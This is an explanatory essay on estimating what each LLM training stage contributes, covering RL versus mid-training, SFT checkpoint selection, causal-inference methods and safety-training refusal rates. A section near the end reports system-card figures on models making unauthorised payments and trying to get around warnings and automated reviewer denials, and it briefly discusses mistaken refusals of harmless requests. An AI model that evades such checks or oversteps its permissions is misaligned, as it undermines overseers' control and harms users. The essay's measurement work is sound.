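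The main base model was pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Each RL run then used about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems like those in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The most useful training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve within 128 attempts. When the training problems were easier or much harder than these, the reward soon stopped rising.

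Zhang and colleagues call this useful range the model's "edge of competence". It depends on the checkpoint as well as the problems, so the same RL dataset can be at the edge for one model and too hard for another. This may explain part of the dispute over whether RL adds new ability, since the negative results mostly come from mathematics and programming, which pretraining already covers well.

Further experiments kept the RL stage fixed and changed the pretraining data. In one, pretraining included problems of every difficulty set in one kind of story, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, set in a second kind. RL used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve harder problems of that kind during RL. At 1% it did, and the gains in pass@128 reached 60%. The measured effect of this RL stage could therefore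 be large or almost zero, depending on the content of 1% of the pretraining data.

In another experiment, they varied the share of the hardest pretraining problems. RL helped most when this share was moderate. At a 20% share, RL raised pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With more hard problems in pretraining, the final scores were higher but RL added less. So the interaction can change sign, because a little relevant pretraining makes RL more effective but a lot leaves less for RL to improve.

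### Mid-training or RL at the same compute

Zhang and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed budget between mid-training and RL. They converted the cost of RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

T = (5/3) × N × r × L

N is the number of problems, r is the number of answers per problem (six) and L is the length of a problem and its answer in tokens. The factor is 5/3 because RL generates each token, checks it against a reference copy of the model and then trains on it. These steps take 2, 2 and 6 units of compute per parameter, a total of 10, compared with 6 for training alone.

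On problems with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. Spending 80% of the budget on RL gave the best pass@1 on these problems, but spending 20% was best for problems with 11 to 14 operations.

The compute budgets may not have been quite equal. The formula sets L to 2,048 tokens, the maximum length, so RL probably used less compute than the formula counts whenever answers were shorter. The description of the main experiment also pairs 100 steps of RL with 1 billion tokens of mid-training, although the formula equates those steps to about 2.1 billion tokens.

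The advantage of mid-training also depends on the budget. In further experiments with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems, although the mixed pipelines still had better pass@1. The 10.8% is therefore not a general estimate of how much mid-training helps.

### Does a better score before RL mean a better final model?

Developers often choose the SFT checkpoint with the highest score and then run RL on it. This works if RL adds about the same amount to every checkpoint. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested whether it does in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using over a million GPU hours, and averaged each model's scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

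For one set of Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Repeating the SFT data eight times instead of twice raised scores after SFT but clearly lowered them after RL. Training on the shortest examples also raised scores quickly during SFT but led to weaker final models than training on randomly chosen examples. With Qwen3-4B, more passes through the SFT data made the final result worse, even though scores after SFT were well above the base model's.

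Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of the final score after RL. One is generalisation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out SFT examples. When it rises, the model is overfitting and tends to gain less from RL. The other is pass@64 after SFT, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts, since RL can reinforce those correct answers. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with the final score, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

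| What differed in SFT | Model | pass@1 | Generalisation loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Generalisation loss has no entry in the last two rows because the models were trained on different datasets, which makes their losses hard to compare. The pass@1 correlations are still fairly high, so the usual method is better than choosing at random. It fails mainly when a developer raises the SFT score by repeating data or picking easy examples.

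The predictors may be less reliable than they appear in the table. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of these tests because its final scores were close together, so we don't know how well the predictors work for the model on which SFT scores were most misleading. They also ran RL at least four times for each recipe, evaluated several checkpoints per run and reported the best result. This inflates the final scores, but it affects the rankings less if all the scores rise by a similar amount.

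### Showing the same data at different times

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mid-training corpus fixed and varies when a model sees it. The corpus has 510 million tokens of worked solutions to puzzles about which person lives on which floor of a tower. The model has 124 million parameters and was pretrained on 20 billion tokens of other text. In the staged version, it trains on the corpus between pretraining and RL. In the mixed version, it sees the corpus during the last fifth of pretraining and again during RL. The RL puzzles combine clues in ways that never appear in the worked solutions.

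The six staged set-ups differed in the number of passes through the corpus and the peak learning rate. The scores are percentages on the new kinds of puzzle.

| Passes | Learning rate | pass@1 before RL | pass@16 before RL | pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 1.19 | 8.34 | 21.79 |
| 1 | low | 2.09 | 15.97 | 12.24 |
| 2 | high | 1.86 | 12.77 | 24.54 |
| 2 | low | 2.05 | 13.43 | 12.74 |
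| 4 | high | 2.02 | 12.77 | 15.15 |
| 4 | low | 1.85 | 11.88 | 18.82 |

The set-up with the best scores before RL finished last. Across the six set-ups, the rank correlation between the score before RL and the final score is −0.83 for pass@1 and −0.75 for pass@16. Six set-ups are too few to establish that a higher score before RL harms the final result, especially when pass@1 before RL varies by less than a point. But the table shows that sampling more answers won't always identify the best checkpoint, despite the high correlations Kang and colleagues found. Qu argues that developers should judge mid-training by how well it prepares a model for later stages. On this evidence, the only sure way to do that is to run RL from several checkpoints.

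The best mixed models beat the best staged model after RL, although every mixed model had a lower pass@1 before RL. But the models differed in more than timing. The heaviest mixture went through the corpus about four times before RL, while the best staged model went through it twice. The staged models also saw no ordinary text during mid-training and forgot much of what they had learned. The best staged model's loss on held-out pretraining text rose from 2.5 to 12.4, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. Developers usually keep some general data in mid-training to prevent such forgetting, so a more typical staged pipeline might have done better.

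Song and colleagues better isolated the effect of timing in a larger experiment, using a 760-million-parameter model and a mix of web text, mathematics and code. They compared four schedules for adding this data during RL on mathematics, each with a planned average share of 0.5%. Mathematics scores were similar under all four. Front-loading the data and stopping halfway through gave better coding and science scores than spreading it evenly, but made the model worse at predicting held-out text from the corpus. In a separate test, models that had seen more of this data during RL on mathematics had lower coding scores than the staged model before a later round of RL on coding, but higher scores after it.

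When stages overlap like this, there is no separate mid-training stage to remove. A developer can still ask what would happen if the model saw certain data earlier, later or not at all, and the same question applies to ordinary pipelines.

### Do small experiments carry over to large models?

The small experiments are good evidence that stages can interact strongly, because the researchers controlled everything the models saw. PRISM and the Kang experiments support this with much larger models. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* adds some theoretical support, with a mathematical framework in which varied pretraining data builds abilities that stay hidden until post-training activates them. In that framework, RL keeps improving with more data as long as the tasks aren't too difficult, which fits the idea of an edge of competence.

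The specific numbers are much less likely to carry over. In the Zhang experiment, 1% of pretraining was about 100 million tokens, or one per parameter. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, 1% would be 150 billion. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. The share needed also varied within the study. When the rarer stories included problems of every difficulty, 0.1% was enough for RL to improve performance on them, even if RL used only the common stories.

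Large models also learn from far more varied data. A small model trained on generated problems may have only one source for a given skill, so removing that source removes the skill. A large model's training data probably covers the same skill in textbooks, forum posts and code, so removing one of them may have little effect. I therefore expect sharp thresholds to be rarer in large models, though nobody has tested this directly.

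Results don't always carry over between models of similar size. Kang and colleagues gave Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3-4B the same SFT and RL data. More SFT examples improved Mistral's final score but left Qwen3's about the same. There is at least as much reason for caution when applying results from a 100-million-parameter model to one a thousand times larger.

One way to check is to fill in the two-by-two table at two or three model sizes and see whether the interaction keeps the same sign and roughly the same magnitude. The RL runs need to be long enough, because the model that improves fastest at first may not finish with the highest score, as Kang and colleagues note from earlier work.

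## What can be estimated without new training runs?

Control runs need spare compute and access to the training pipeline, and many people who want to know what a training stage did have neither. They may still have saved checkpoints, a log of which examples were used in training and when, each example's filter score, or a public table of other people's models. Economists have worked with similar records for decades, and their methods can be used on language models with some changes. Each method replaces the missing control run with an assumption.

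### Following trained and held-out examples over time

Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed rather than their final values. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses it to measure memorisation, which the paper defines as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict that text.

Let g be the training step at which the model sees text x, and c the step of the checkpoint under test. Y_c(x; g) is the log-probability that this checkpoint gives x. Y_c(x; ∞) is the log-probability it would have given x without ever training on it. The estimand is

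τ(g, c) = E[Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞) | the model saw x at step g]

This is an average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), which equals the average treatment effect (ATE) if the developer shuffled the data. The two can differ if a curriculum put easy texts first.

We can't observe Y_c(x; ∞) for a text the model has seen, so held-out texts have to stand in. The simplest estimator subtracts their average log-probability from that of the trained texts. It is biased if the held-out texts are easier or harder to predict, for instance because the developer removed duplicates from the training set only. Difference-in-differences also subtracts the gap that existed just before the model saw the batch. Writing Ȳ for a group average, the estimate is

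[Ȳ_c(trained) − Ȳ_{g−1}(trained)] − [Ȳ_c(held out) − Ȳ_{g−1}(held out)]

Suppose the log-probability per token rises from −3.0 to −2.6 on the trained texts and from −3.2 to −2.9 on the held-out ones. The two sets differ by 0.3 after training, but they already differed by 0.2 before it, so the estimate is 0.1.

The method needs two assumptions. One is "no anticipation", which means that training on a text has no effect before it happens. This can fail with people, because someone who expects a place on a training course may stop looking for work. A network can't react to a batch it hasn't seen, so the assumption usually holds if the earlier checkpoint precedes the batch.

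"Parallel trends" means that the trained texts would have improved as much as the held-out ones if the model had not trained on them. This assumption is more doubtful in post-training. If the developer picked prompts that the model had just failed, their scores would have risen anyway, like trainees' earnings after Ashenfelter's dip. Different starting scores can also bias the estimate. Suppose a stage removes a quarter of the errors on every prompt, whether or not it trained on that prompt. Hard trained prompts go from 20% to 40%, and easy held-out prompts go from 70% to 77.5%. The estimated effect is 12.5 points, although training on a particular prompt made no difference. Researchers can check for such bias by applying the formula to two checkpoints saved before the model saw either group, where the estimate should be close to zero.

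Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a suite of open models from 2023 with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers published the data order and a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. The researchers sampled about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones and measured their log-probabilities at 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and kept it longer, while the smallest kept nothing measurable. Memorisation just after a model trained on a batch was strongest when the learning rate was high. At the end of the first pass through the data, many early batches showed no statistically significant trace, and the last batches showed the strongest.

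These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the estimator works on any single-pass run with saved checkpoints and a record of the data order. Many SFT runs make several passes. After the first pass, the model has seen every training example, so only the held-out set can be used for comparison.

### Why this method removes most of a stage's effect

It is tempting to use the same formula to measure a whole stage. Suppose a model's score on the trained prompts rises from 40 to 65, while its score on comparable held-out prompts rises from 42 to 58. The estimate is

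(65 − 40) − (58 − 42) = 25 − 16 = 9

These 9 points are the effect of training on those particular prompts. The stage also raised scores by 16 points on prompts it never used, and the formula subtracts that general gain. For most purposes the 16 points matter more, because users will mostly send prompts that weren't in the training data.

The cause is interference, meaning that treating one unit changes the outcome of another. The same problem arises in a vaccine trial within a single town, where unvaccinated people catch fewer infections because their neighbours are immune, so comparing the two groups understates the vaccination campaign's effect. Interference is normal in a language model because every training example changes the same weights. To describe it, we need to say what happened to the rest of the data as well as to the prompts in question.

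| Training received | Score on the trained prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| The rest of the stage, without these prompts | about 56 |
| The whole stage | 65 |

The middle row is an estimate, calculated by adding the held-out gain of 16 to the starting score of 40. Difference-in-differences compares the last row with this estimate, while subtracting the frozen checkpoint's score compares the last row with the first.

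Interference can also make the estimate too large. If the stage had lowered the held-out score from 42 to 36, the formula would give 25 + 6 = 31, more than the stage added on any prompt.

Removing the general gain is correct when measuring memorisation, because the aim is to find what the model learned from that particular text. Leaving out one of about 100 million sequences would also hardly change the model's performance on held-out text. A developer can similarly treat the 9 points as the part of a gain that is specific to the training prompts.

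Difference-in-differences can help estimate the effect of a whole stage if the comparison is another model. Suppose a company updates one of its two models in the same month that a benchmark changes its judge. The updated model's score rises by 8 points and the unchanged model's by 3. If the new judge affects both models' scores equally, the update added 5 points. The unchanged model shares no training with the updated one, so the subtraction removes only the effect of the new judge.

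### Examples on either side of a cut-off

Many filters score every example and keep those above a cut-off. Examples just above and just below it are nearly alike, but only those above go into training. A sudden jump in the outcome at that point is therefore probably an effect of selection. Regression discontinuity estimates the size of the jump. If s is the filter score and k the cut-off, the effect is

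τ = (limit of E[Y | s] as s falls to k) − (limit of E[Y | s] as s rises to k)

Few examples lie exactly at the cut-off, so analysts take a window around it and fit

Y = f(s) + τW + error

where f is a smooth function, often a straight line, and W is 1 for kept examples and 0 for the rest. A wide window contains more data but depends more on the shape of f. The main assumption is continuity: without selection, the average outcome would change smoothly across the cut-off. That fails if something else changes at the same point, for instance if the developer also adds reasoning traces to every example that passes.

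Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) apply this design to the vocabularies of language models in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary, repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of pieces into a new one. This ranks the pieces, and the developer keeps, say, the first 32,000. A string that narrowly makes the list becomes a single token, while one that narrowly misses it stays in two parts.

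The researchers compared strings within a window of 5,000 around the cut-off. In a model with 57 million parameters, having its own token raised a string's average log-probability from −10.60 to −7.72, an increase of 2.88, which makes the string roughly 17 times as probable. At 850 million parameters, the increase was about 1, which makes the string about 2.7 times as probable. The estimates were unstable with windows under 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. They apply to strings near the cut-off, although the nearly flat trend on either side suggests that the effects may extend further.

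Lesci and colleagues had to train new models for this, because even the developers of open models rarely publish the ranking beyond the cut-off. Post-training developers can avoid this extra training by keeping the scores of the examples they reject, then sampling the finished model's answers to prompts near the cut-off. If the fitted pass rate is 55% just below the cut-off and 60% just above it, including a prompt adds about 5 points for prompts near the cut-off. The same model answers both groups, so this estimate also leaves out the general gain.

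Pass-rate filters don't suit the design well. Eight attempts per prompt allow only nine possible scores, spaced 12.5 percentage points apart, so no prompts fall just above or just below the cut-off.

### Weighting, and what a strict filter rules out

If selection involves some chance, we can reweight the examples to undo it. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that an example with recorded characteristics x gets selected. Weighting each example by one over the probability of what actually happened to it gives

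ATE = average of W·Y / e(x) − average of (1 − W)·Y / (1 − e(x))

where both averages run over the whole pool. In this invented pool of 200 prompts, the developer kept each hard prompt with probability 0.8 and each easy one with probability 0.2.

| | Hard, kept | Hard, left out | Easy, kept | Easy, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Score after training | 50 | 40 | 90 | 80 |
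| Weight | 1.25 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |

Without weights, the kept prompts average 58 and the others 72, so training on a prompt seems to lower its score by 14 points. With weights, both groups represent 100 hard and 100 easy prompts. The kept prompts then average 70 and the others 60, which gives the correct effect of 10 points. This is again the effect of including a prompt, not of the stage.

The key assumption is unconfoundedness, which means that selection is as good as random among examples with the same recorded characteristics. A developer can be confident of this if the sampler logged each selection probability, but not if they have to reconstruct the probabilities from old logs. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to adjust records from a router.

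Weights can also carry a measured gain over to a different set of prompts. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, start from the standard formula for predicting a model's loss on a target distribution Q from examples drawn from P:

E_Q[loss] = E_P[(Q(x) / P(x)) × loss]

We can replace the loss with each item's gain over the starting checkpoint. Suppose a stage adds 20 points on hard prompts and 5 on easy ones. If 80% of the test is hard, the average gain is 17 points. If only 20% of users' prompts are hard, hard items get a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and easy items get 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The average gain for users is then 8 points. This estimate includes the general gain because it is measured against the frozen checkpoint. A "doubly robust" version adds a model that predicts the loss from the text, and the estimate is right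 if either the weights or that model is correct.

These estimates all require overlap, which a strict filter removes. If the developer keeps every prompt that scores above 0.7 and no others, e(x) is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below. No kept prompt then has a left-out counterpart with the same score, and the formula divides by zero. More data from the same filter wouldn't help. A regression would still estimate the average effect of inclusion, but only by extending a fitted line to cases that never occurred. The same lack of overlap makes some control arms in the earlier designs impossible to build.

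Even with a strict filter, we can still estimate two things. Comparing prompts just above and just below the cut-off gives the jump in results there, and comparing the trained model with the frozen checkpoint from before the stage gives the stage's total effect on both kept and rejected prompts.

Noise in the filter can also help. Suppose the developer keeps a prompt if the base model solves it at most twice in eight attempts. The recorded count decides whether a prompt is kept, so a prompt's true pass rate determines only its probability of being kept. For a true pass rate of 30%, that probability is 55%. With enough fresh samples to estimate the true pass rates accurately, the developer can calculate these probabilities and use them to weight the prompts. This works only in the middle of the range, since a prompt with a pass rate of 5% is kept 99% of the time and one with a pass rate of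 80% almost never is.

A developer planning a future run could include a random 5% of the prompts that the filter would reject. If the filter would reject 1,000 prompts, 50 would be included, each representing 20 of the 1,000. The standard error of their pass rate could be as high as 7 percentage points, which is imprecise but much better than having no comparison.

### Using chance events in the logs

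An instrument is something that changes who gets the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. With Z for the instrument and D for the treatment, the effect is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

Random data order makes it possible to estimate the effect of training on a prompt without a new run. Suppose an RLVR run shuffles its prompts and stops halfway through the pool. Of the prompts in the first half, 60% cause an update, because the algorithm skips prompts whose sampled answers all get the same reward. None in the second half do. Chance alone decided which half a prompt was in, so the two halves can be compared fairly. Comparing the used prompts with the skipped ones would be misleading, because the skipped ones are mostly very easy or very hard. If the final model solves 53% of the first half and 50% of the second, training on the prompts that caused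 updates raised their solve rate by 3 / 0.6 = 5 points.

The crucial assumption is that being in the first half matters only through those updates. This is plausible here because a skipped prompt leaves the weights unchanged. It would be much less plausible if we compared early and late prompts after a full run, because order would also change how recently the model was trained on each prompt and the learning rate at that moment, and the Pythia results suggest that both matter. When every prompt in the first half causes an update, the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to a simple randomised comparison.

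Frauen and colleagues also point to work that applies instrumental variables to preference data, where some responses are more likely than others to reach an annotator. This requires a chance event that affects which responses annotators see without affecting how they judge them, which is hard to find.

### Comparing models that other people trained

Outsiders often have only a leaderboard to work from. If most of its preference-trained models started from a strong base and most of its SFT-only models from a weak one, the average difference between the two groups includes the difference between their bases. Because the base model affects everything measured later, the first remedy is to compare only models that share a base.

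Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, which listed 4,576 models with scores on six benchmarks. They identified the base model for 3,360 of them. The leaderboard's "base model" column was little help because the model listed there was usually itself fine-tuned.

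They then looked for a few hidden skills behind the scores. In their model, each model's benchmark scores x are a linear mixture of its skills z, and each skill depends on earlier skills plus variation of its own:

x = Gz, with z_i = Σ_j w_ij z_j + e_i

The mixture G is the same for every base model, but the links w can differ. Three skills fitted the models built on four bases, two from Llama and two from Qwen. Jin and colleagues interpret the skills as general problem-solving, instruction following and mathematics, with each supporting the next.

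To test the last link, they fine-tuned models on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, and looked at the hardest MATH problems. The scores are percentages.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | 23 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | 29 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | 13 | 12 |

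MATH improved for the two Qwen models but not for Llama or Gemma. The "before" scores come from the leaderboard, so if the researchers' test set-up differed from the leaderboard's, that could explain part of a 3 to 5 point gain. Some of the fitted link between the instruction-following and mathematics skills is also built in, because the first is a mixture of IFEval and MATH scores and the second is almost identical to the MATH score.

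The results also depend on which base models the analysis includes. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller ones, the first skill became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following, while the link from instruction following to mathematics was more robust. They warn that their causal conclusions apply only to the four original base models.

Grouping models by base removes the base as a common cause, but others remain. For example, a team with the budget for preference training may also have better SFT data, and leaderboards don't record budgets or data quality. The paper's most useful advice for measuring a training stage is to estimate the stage's effect separately for each base, since the same fine-tuning can help one model and do nothing for another.

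### Gain scores or adjusted scores?

Even with a shared base and a clean log, two common ways to account for starting scores can lead to different conclusions about whether the effect is positive. One compares gains, and the other compares final scores after adjusting for the starting score, usually with a regression.

Suppose the prompts selected for training rise from 30 to 40, while the others start at 70 and stay there. Comparing gains gives 10 − 0 = 10 points in favour of selection. Now suppose that within each group, a prompt that starts 10 points higher ends only 5 points higher on average, a slope of 0.5. The adjusted difference is

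(40 − 70) − 0.5 × (30 − 70) = −30 + 20 = −10

This is Lord's paradox, which the psychometrician Frederic Lord described in 1967. In his example, the average weights of male and female students do not change over a year at college. One statistician concludes that the college diet affected neither group. Another compares men and women who started at the same weight and finds that the men ended up heavier.

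The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and which estimate to use depends on how the prompts were selected. If the filter used only the recorded base scores, selected and unselected prompts with the same recorded score are comparable, and the adjusted estimate accounts for regression to the mean. But with a strict cut-off, no selected prompt has the same score as an unselected one, so the estimate depends on the fitted line being correct.

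If the developer instead selected by topic, taking geometry and leaving algebra, each prompt's score tends to regress towards the average for its own topic. A geometry prompt that scored 50 was probably lucky, while an algebra prompt with the same score was probably unlucky, so treating them as equals is a mistake. Comparing gains is better if the two topics would otherwise have improved by the same amount. Sampling the frozen checkpoint many more times makes the choice of method matter less, because much of the gap between the two methods' estimates comes from noise in the starting scores. Some of the gap will remain if high scores have less room to rise.

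### LaLonde's test of adjustment

Economists have tested whether such adjustments work. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reviews Robert LaLonde's 1986 study, which used data from the National Supported Work programme. The programme had randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to receive training or not. In the experiment, training raised annual earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men.

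LaLonde then replaced the experimental control group with people from national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment would have to do. He tried seven regression models, some based on the change in earnings and others adjusting for earlier earnings. The estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. Testing how well each model fitted the data did little to help identify the estimates close to the truth. Part of the problem was a lack of overlap between the trainees and the men in the surveys. The trainees had earned an average of about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the surveys had averaged about $14,000 or $19,000, depending on the survey.

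Dehejia and Wahba got a more hopeful result in 1999. They studied a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also recorded. The experimental effect for this subset was $1,794. They used propensity scores to keep only the survey members who resembled the trainees, and their estimates came close to that figure. By contrast, *Covariates in Difference-in-Differences*, a tutorial that repeats the test, reports that simple difference-in-differences with one of the surveys gives $3,621 for the same trainees, about twice the experimental effect.

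Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data and found that modern methods give similar estimates once there is good overlap. But the methods could agree and still be wrong, because they may all rely on the same false assumption. So the researchers also ran placebo tests, in which they estimated the effect of training on earnings from before it began. The true effect is zero, but the estimates generally were not, so the close match with the experiment may have been partly luck.

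A developer who wrote the filter and logged its inputs is in a stronger position than LaLonde because they know why each example was included. Someone adjusting leaderboard scores is probably in a weaker position because they know little about each model and even less about its data. Both can run a placebo test by applying their method to scores from before the training stage. A developer with even one randomised comparison can also repeat LaLonde's exercise by checking whether the logs alone give the same answer.

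### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

When no test can rule out a missing variable, sensitivity analysis asks how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Lin and colleagues adapt a bound from econometrics to language models. For a weighted estimate, it has the form

|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Two of these terms come from the data. σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the recorded variables, and ν is the square root of the average squared weight, which is large when overlap is poor. The others describe the missing variable. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the missing variable would explain. C_D² is the proportional increase in the average squared weight if the variable were used to compute the weights. ρ measures how strongly the variable's effect on the predicted outcome correlates with its effect on the weights,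 and is 1 in the worst case.

In the earlier example, the gain was 17 points on the test, and weighting gave an estimate of 8 points for users. The weights were 0.25 for 80% of the items and 4 for the other 20%, so ν is about 1.8. If σ is 40 points, C_Y² and C_D² are both 0.05, and ρ is 1, the bias is at most 0.05 × 40 × 1.8 = 3.6 points. The gain for users then lies between 4.4 and 11.6 points, leaving sampling error aside. With the same σ and ρ, the range includes zero if C_Y² and C_D² are both above about 0.11.

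Lin and colleagues distinguish missing variables that lie outside the text, such as who wrote a prompt, from those that are in the text but get lost when a model turns it into a list of numbers. A reader could see the second kind, but the adjustment can't use them. Nobody can calculate the strength of either kind directly, but a developer can leave out a recorded variable, such as topic, measure how much it would have explained, and use that as a benchmark. If topic comes out at 0.03 on both measures, a hidden factor would have to be nearly four times as strong as topic on each to put the 8-point gain in doubt.

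## How much do safety and helpfulness training add?

Developers use safety training to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and helpfulness training to make it useful for everything else. Each can undo part of the other, so describing the result takes at least two scores, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it refuses by mistake. The first score isn't enough because a model could get a perfect one by refusing every request, including the harmless ones.

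A stage effect also needs a comparison model that skipped the stage, and for safety training it is often unclear which model that is.

### Which models to compare

Besides the base model and the released model, some developers train a helpful-only model, which learns to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They use it to test for dangerous abilities, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The percentages below are invented.

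| | Base | Helpful-only | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 50 | 10 | 95 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 | 1 | 4 |

On harmful requests, the released model's refusal score is 45 points higher than the base model's, which is the total effect of post-training. It is 85 points higher than the helpful-only model's, which is the effect of safety training. The total is smaller because helpfulness training taught the model to comply, lowering the base model's refusal score by 40 points. On harmless requests, safety training added 3 points of mistaken refusals, but the released model still makes fewer of them than the base model.

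The 85 points are a stage effect only if the developer added safety training to the helpful-only model, or trained both models from the same checkpoint with the same helpfulness data. When a stage mixes safety and helpfulness examples, as Apertus's SFT does, the developer has to train a helpful-only version separately and decide whether to replace the missing safety examples with others or train for less time.

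Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. This gap is useful for judging the risk of releasing weights, but it doesn't measure the effect of safety training, because a model that has lost its safeguards may differ from one that never had them.

Outsiders rarely have access to a helpful-only model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, one of several companies' instruction-tuned models it tested, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. The companies haven't published their safety data or methods, so the test can't show why. The paper's main experiments therefore start from base models, and the researchers control the training that follows.

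Developers also publish system cards, which are safety reports on new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly compares Astra with an earlier release, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are percentages of test runs, and lower is better.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace tasks, no confirmation policy | A misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8 | 3.4 |
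| Workplace tasks, with confirmation policy | The same | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| A warning blocks the task | Trying to get around the warning | 64 | 19 |
| An automatic reviewer denies an action | Trying to get around the denial | 5 | 0 |

None of these differences isolates the effect of a single training stage. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. The card also labels the results without the confirmation policy "Base Model", but here the term means the trained model without an extra instruction, not a pretrained checkpoint.

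That instruction, which users get by default, tells the model when to ask the user for approval. It lowers Sol's failure rate by 10.8 points and Astra's by only 0.4, so Astra's lead shrinks from 15.4 points without the instruction to 5.0 with it. Instructing Sol, the older model, therefore produces much of the improvement that Astra shows without the instruction.

### What post-training did to GPT-4

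OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compares a commercial model with its base model. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed what the model could do. But the averages don't show how many answers changed. Qwen2.5-7B's small net gain from instruction tuning, for example, was the result of many changes in both directions.

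Post-training had a clearer effect on calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. On part of MMLU, the average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 for the post-trained one. A user could trust the base model's probabilities more, even though both models had about the same amount of knowledge.

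The exam result no longer generalizes well to post-training as a whole, because RLVR has produced much larger gains in mathematics. The evidence on calibration is weaker. Tu and colleagues compare two post-trained models rather than a model and its base, and they measure stated confidence, which differs from the probability a model assigns to an answer.

### Base models that already refuse

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, so safety training can't be credited with every refusal by the released model. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models and their chat versions 100 harmful instructions each and counted the responses that began with a common refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. Chat training therefore added 42 percentage points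 to the refusal rate on harmful instructions. The true increase may be smaller, because this method misses refusals in unusual words, which base models are more likely to write.

The prompt can affect refusal rates more than the training does. A commenter on the post reports that Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only marked the user's and assistant's turns. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. If safety training brought Pythia's refusal rate to 95%, it would seem to add 82 percentage points compared with the first prompt, or subtract 5 compared with the second.

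One likely reason for these refusals is that recent pretraining data contain conversations with AI assistants. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose web text predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests, usually in short, blunt sentences unlike a chat model's. Commenters noted that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data and Alibaba had put instruction data into Qwen2's, which might also explain the refusals. Kissane and colleagues warn that the 2024 rates are specific to the models and prompts they tested.

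Olmo 3 is a more recent case with public training data. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the 7B base model on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar. Without any safety training stage, the model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and only 5.5% of the safe ones. They also found paragraphs in the model's training data that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI".

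Refusal and harm were graded separately. The base model refused about 56% of the unsafe requests and gave harmful responses to 27.3%, so about 16% of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful. Safety training can therefore raise the refusal rate on this test by up to 44 points, but it can lower the rate of harmful responses by at most 27. A developer who reports only refusals would overstate the improvement.

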